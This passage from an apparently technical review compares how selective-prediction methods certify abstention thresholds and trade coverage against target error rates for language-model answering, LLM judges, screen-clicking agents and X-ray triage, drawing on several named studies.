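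Balaji found this pattern in simulations, where certificates are most often wrong when a procedure rarely issues them. A split passes because its tuning half happens to contain few confident errors. Some of the excess is an artefact of splitting a fixed dataset, since the errors missing from the tuning half must all be in the test half. But an operator whose procedure only just certifies a threshold should still suspect that the tuning set contained unusually few confident errors by chance.

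Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA failed to pass at a 5% error rate in 99 of 100 splits, probably because of a risk floor, an error rate that no threshold can get below. A shortage of labels is an unlikely cause, because a threshold can pass with only 59 released answers if none is wrong, and the small variation between splits implies several thousand tuning questions. The score was semantic entropy, so even the strictest threshold releases every unanimous answer. If slightly more than 5% of those answers are wrong, the system can't reach 5%, and more labels won't help. The one split that passed had a test error of 5.7%, which fits this explanation.

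These results don't show what would happen at 1%, although some of the datasets were large enough to test it. The tuning half of CommonsenseQA in COIN had 5,478 questions. A threshold fixed in advance that released 299 of them, all answered correctly, would have supported a 1% claim at about 5% coverage. COIN's smallest dataset, which has 218 questions about images, was too small for this. Its tuning half has 109 questions, and even a model that answered all of them correctly would have an upper bound of 2.7% on its error rate.

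The TriviaQA figures also depend on a lenient grader. Dong and Shinnou count an answer as right if a sentence-similarity model rates it at least 0.6 similar to the reference answer. By this measure Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, is wrong on only 16% of the questions. With Kotte's exact matching, the average error rate over five models was 44%. Exact matching rejects many right answers that use different words, so 44% is probably too high. But a similarity score can accept a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong city or year.

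The grading method can determine whether a system answers at all. Badshah and colleagues compared three ways of grading answers as right or wrong, using the same judge and questions. On NQ-Open, at a 15% target error rate, the judge gave a verdict on 56% of the answers when a language model did the grading and on none when the grading required an exact match.

### Language models as judges

In that study, a judge model makes an error when it gives a wrong verdict on another model's answer. If the judge is unsure, it can search the web before it abstains. The researchers tested four judges on two models' answers to four question sets, for a total of 32 combinations.

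At a target error rate of 5%, coverage ranged from 0% to 21% and rounded to zero in more than half of the combinations. Outside TriviaQA, only one combination had coverage above 2%.

Coverage, the share of answers on which a judge gives a verdict, can drop abruptly as the target error rate is lowered. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the Qwen3-8B judge covered 87% of one model's answers at a 10% target and none at 5%. With web search, its verdicts were wrong 12% of the time, so a confidence score that ranked every correct verdict above every wrong one would have allowed 93% coverage at 5%. The smaller Qwen3-4B judge fell from 91% coverage at a 15% target to 1% at 10%. Good coverage at 10% is therefore weak evidence of good coverage at 5%, and there is no reason to expect a smaller drop between 5% and 1%.

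Having too few labels explains only part of this. When the researchers increased the Qwen3-8B judge's tuning set from 200 to 1,500 cases, coverage on TriviaQA at a 5% target rose from 2% to 15%, so a hospital in that position would gain from labelling more cases. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, coverage stayed at zero. The judge must have been making confident errors there that no threshold could remove while keeping coverage useful.

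The low observed errors may also understate how often a judge is wrong when it gives a verdict. On PopQA, the Qwen3-14B judge averaged 2% error at the 5% target, with 19% coverage. The published error is 0% where a judge never gave a verdict, so splits without a threshold seem to count as having no errors. In the splits where this judge did give verdicts, its error rate may well have been much closer to 5%.

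Answers from a stronger model were harder to judge. At a 10% target on PopQA, the three larger judges gave verdicts on 87% to 89% of the answers from Qwen3-8B, but on only 4% to 7% of those from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers attribute the general difficulty to the larger model's answers being more varied and requiring more knowledge to check. An operator who upgrades the answering model but keeps the old judge could lose most of the judge's coverage.

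In a check that resembles real deployment, the study's researchers repeated the web searches for two of the question sets about three months later, keeping the old thresholds. Many of the top results had changed, but they apparently provided equally useful evidence. On TriviaQA at a 5% target, coverage rose from 12% to 17%, and the observed error rose from about 3% to 4%.

### Finding the right button on a screen

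Target error rates are much higher for software that operates a computer by looking at screenshots. The lowest target in Wang, Fan and Wang's results is 34%, although they give the example of an agent that approves a payment by mistake, which may be impossible to undo.

The uncertainty score requires no access to the model's internals. The method runs the model ten times on the same instruction, and the model picks one place to click each time. The method then draws a density map of the ten points, merges neighbouring dense patches into regions, and measures how widely the clicks are spread over them. Uncertainty is high if the second region has nearly as many clicks as the first, or if no region has most of the clicks.

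On ScreenSpot-Pro, a difficult set of screenshots from professional software, six models were wrong on 48% to 59% of clicks when they never abstained. By abstaining on some clicks, five of them could meet a target error rate of 34%. The sixth, GTA1-7B, missed the targets of 34%, 38% and 42%, and the lowest it could meet was 46%. Its overall error rate of 53% was lower than that of several models that met the 34% target, but the score used to decide when to abstain was much worse at separating its right clicks from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the others.

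Wang and colleagues sensibly treat a model's inability to meet a target as useful information, because the operator learns of it before deployment. The same check would presumably have ruled out all of these models for approving payments.

### What reaches 1%

The 1% results in the table come from systems that choose from a fixed list. Only Brom's threshold was certified. Galil and colleagues read their coverage off the test data, so it would be lower with a certified threshold.

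A fixed list of options removes some of the difficulty, because the grader only has to compare two labels and the model assigns a probability to each option, which gives a finely graded score. But fixed options aren't sufficient, since CommonsenseQA also has them and no threshold was found for Vicuna-7B there, even at a 5% error rate.

The language models in the question-answering studies are also small, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and some date from 2023, so we can infer little from them about the best models of 2026. The largest model that Wang and colleagues tested with LEC, Llama-3.1-70B, kept almost all its correct answers on TriviaQA at a 5% target, so that target was easy for it to meet. It would have been the natural model to try at 1%, but the lowest target they tested was 5%.

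### Why 99% sensitivity is not a 1% error rate

Medical software often comes with another kind of strict figure. Suppose a program reports normal chest X-rays on its own and passes the rest to a radiologist. Its developer may fix the *sensitivity*, the share of abnormal X-rays that the program correctly passes on. At 99% sensitivity, it wrongly clears 1% of the abnormal X-rays. Selective risk asks something else, namely what share of the cleared X-rays are abnormal:

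selective risk = missed abnormal X-rays ÷ all X-rays cleared

The answer depends on how common abnormal X-rays are and how many normal ones the program clears. For 10,000 X-rays and 99% sensitivity:

| Abnormal X-rays | Normal X-rays that the program clears | Abnormal ones cleared by mistake | Normal ones cleared | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 20 | 3,200 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 20 | 800 | 2.4% |
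| 60% | 40% | 60 | 1,600 | 3.6% |

The same program could therefore meet a 1% target at a screening clinic and miss it badly at a hospital that receives mostly sick patients, even if its sensitivity is the same at both. A buyer who knows only the sensitivity needs the other two numbers, measured on local patients, to work out the selective risk. The selective risk also doesn't reflect how serious a miss is, since a missed tumour and a missed old rib fracture each count as one abnormal X-ray.

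### Gains from a better model

Qwen2.5-7B has an overall error rate of 21% on CommonsenseQA, only slightly lower than Qwen2.5-3B's 24%. With LEC, however, the larger model's coverage at a 5% target was 51%, compared with 20% for the smaller one. If both models' confidence scores perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, moving to the larger model would raise coverage only from 80% to 83%. Most of the actual gain must therefore come from the larger model's confidence being a better guide to when it is right.

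Choosing a model by accuracy alone can also mean choosing the one that answers fewer questions at the target error rate. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 27% of the same questions, more than Qwen2.5-3B, but at a 5% target error rate it answered 33% of them, while Qwen2.5-3B answered 20%.

### Gains from a better score

An operator can sometimes get a similar improvement without changing the model. Badshah and colleagues' main score was the entropy of the judge's probabilities for "true" and "false". They also trained a small add-on to predict whether the judge's verdict would be correct, which raised coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44% at what appears to be a 10% target.

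This is the same idea as Phillips and colleagues' correctness probe, but the gain here was much larger. The add-on was trained on the tuning cases, and each case was scored by a version trained on the others. An operator with few labels would have to decide how many to use for the score and how many for the threshold.

In *SafeGround*, whether a target was usable depended on the choice of score. At strict targets such as 38%, the score based on how scattered the model's clicks were often allowed a threshold when the average probability of the model's output did not.

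### Gains from passing hard cases to a second model

Another option is to send cases where the first model is uncertain to a second model. Wang and colleagues tested this with LEC on CommonsenseQA at a 5% target error rate. Qwen2.5-3B alone answered 20.3% of the questions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the second model, the pair answered 33.9%.

But Llama-3.1-8B alone answered 33.4%, so the pair gained half a point over the better of the two models. With Qwen2.5-7B as the first model, the gain over that model alone was 0.3 points.

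The first pair may not save computing either. Qwen2.5-3B settled 17% of the questions and passed the other 83% to Llama-3.1-8B. If computing per question is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the pair uses 3 + 0.83 × 8 = 9.6 units per question, while Llama-3.1-8B alone uses 8. Routing saves computing when the first model needs much less of it than the second and settles a large share of the questions.

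The two thresholds also have to be set together. Wang and colleagues found that setting each model's threshold separately for the same target did not keep the combined error rate within it. As an invented example, suppose each model alone would release 100 answers with 5 errors, exactly 5%. The first model answers its 100 questions, including 70 easy ones on which the second model would have made only 1 error. The second model then answers its remaining 30 questions and makes 4 errors. Together, the models release 130 answers with 9 errors, or 6.9%.

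*SafeGround* passes uncertain clicks to Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model from Google. Holo1.5-7B was right on 52.4% of the test clicks and Gemini on 53.3%. Together, at the 34% target, they were right on 58.7%. The two models are about equally accurate, so the gain must come from their being right on different screens. The other combinations gained less. Holo1.5-3B improved by 8 points when Gemini took over its uncertain cases, but together they were only 0.2 points better than Gemini alone.

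This arrangement never abstains, so the 34% error limit applies only to the clicks the first model makes itself. The best pair was wrong on 41% of all clicks. An operator who wants to limit the whole service's error rate has to let the second model abstain too, as LEC does.

In the judge study, web search works in a similar way to a second model. At a 20% target error rate on NQ-Open, the Qwen3-8B judge gave a verdict on 7% of the answers without searching and 82% when it could search. On PopQA, the Qwen3-4B judge went from 4% to 100%. These are by far the largest gains in any of the studies, but they come more from the evidence the search finds than from deciding when to search. A Qwen3-4B judge that searched every time would be wrong on 16% of the PopQA answers, so it could meet a 20% target without ever abstaining. Routing avoids some searches, but it avoided few on the harder question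 sets because the judges relied mostly on what they found on the web.

### Telling a model how sure to be

An operator could instruct a model to answer only if it is more than 99% confident, instead of attaching a score and a threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes this kind of instruction for tests. If the model's confidence is calibrated and it follows the instruction, fewer than 1% of its answers will be wrong.

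The five studies don't test this, because in all of them the threshold is outside the model. An evaluator can test it by giving the model the same questions at several confidence targets and counting the errors among its answers at each target. A model may abstain more often as the target rises and still make more errors than the target allows. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions at a target of 50%, with 90 errors, and 600 at a target of 99%, with 30 errors. Its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, which is still five times the 1% allowed by the higher target.

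*I-CALM* (2026) uses the confidence a model states with each answer as a score, without assuming that it is accurate. The paper sets a cutoff for this score on held-out labelled questions, using Clopper–Pearson bounds with either a Bonferroni correction or fixed-sequence testing from several starting points. If answers with a stated confidence of 99% are wrong 4% of the time, the operator finds this out before deployment.

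Tied scores can be a problem here too. If a model assigns 95% confidence to most of its answers, the operator has very few thresholds to choose from. Asking for more decimal places would produce more thresholds, but they would help only if the extra digits carried information about which answers were right.
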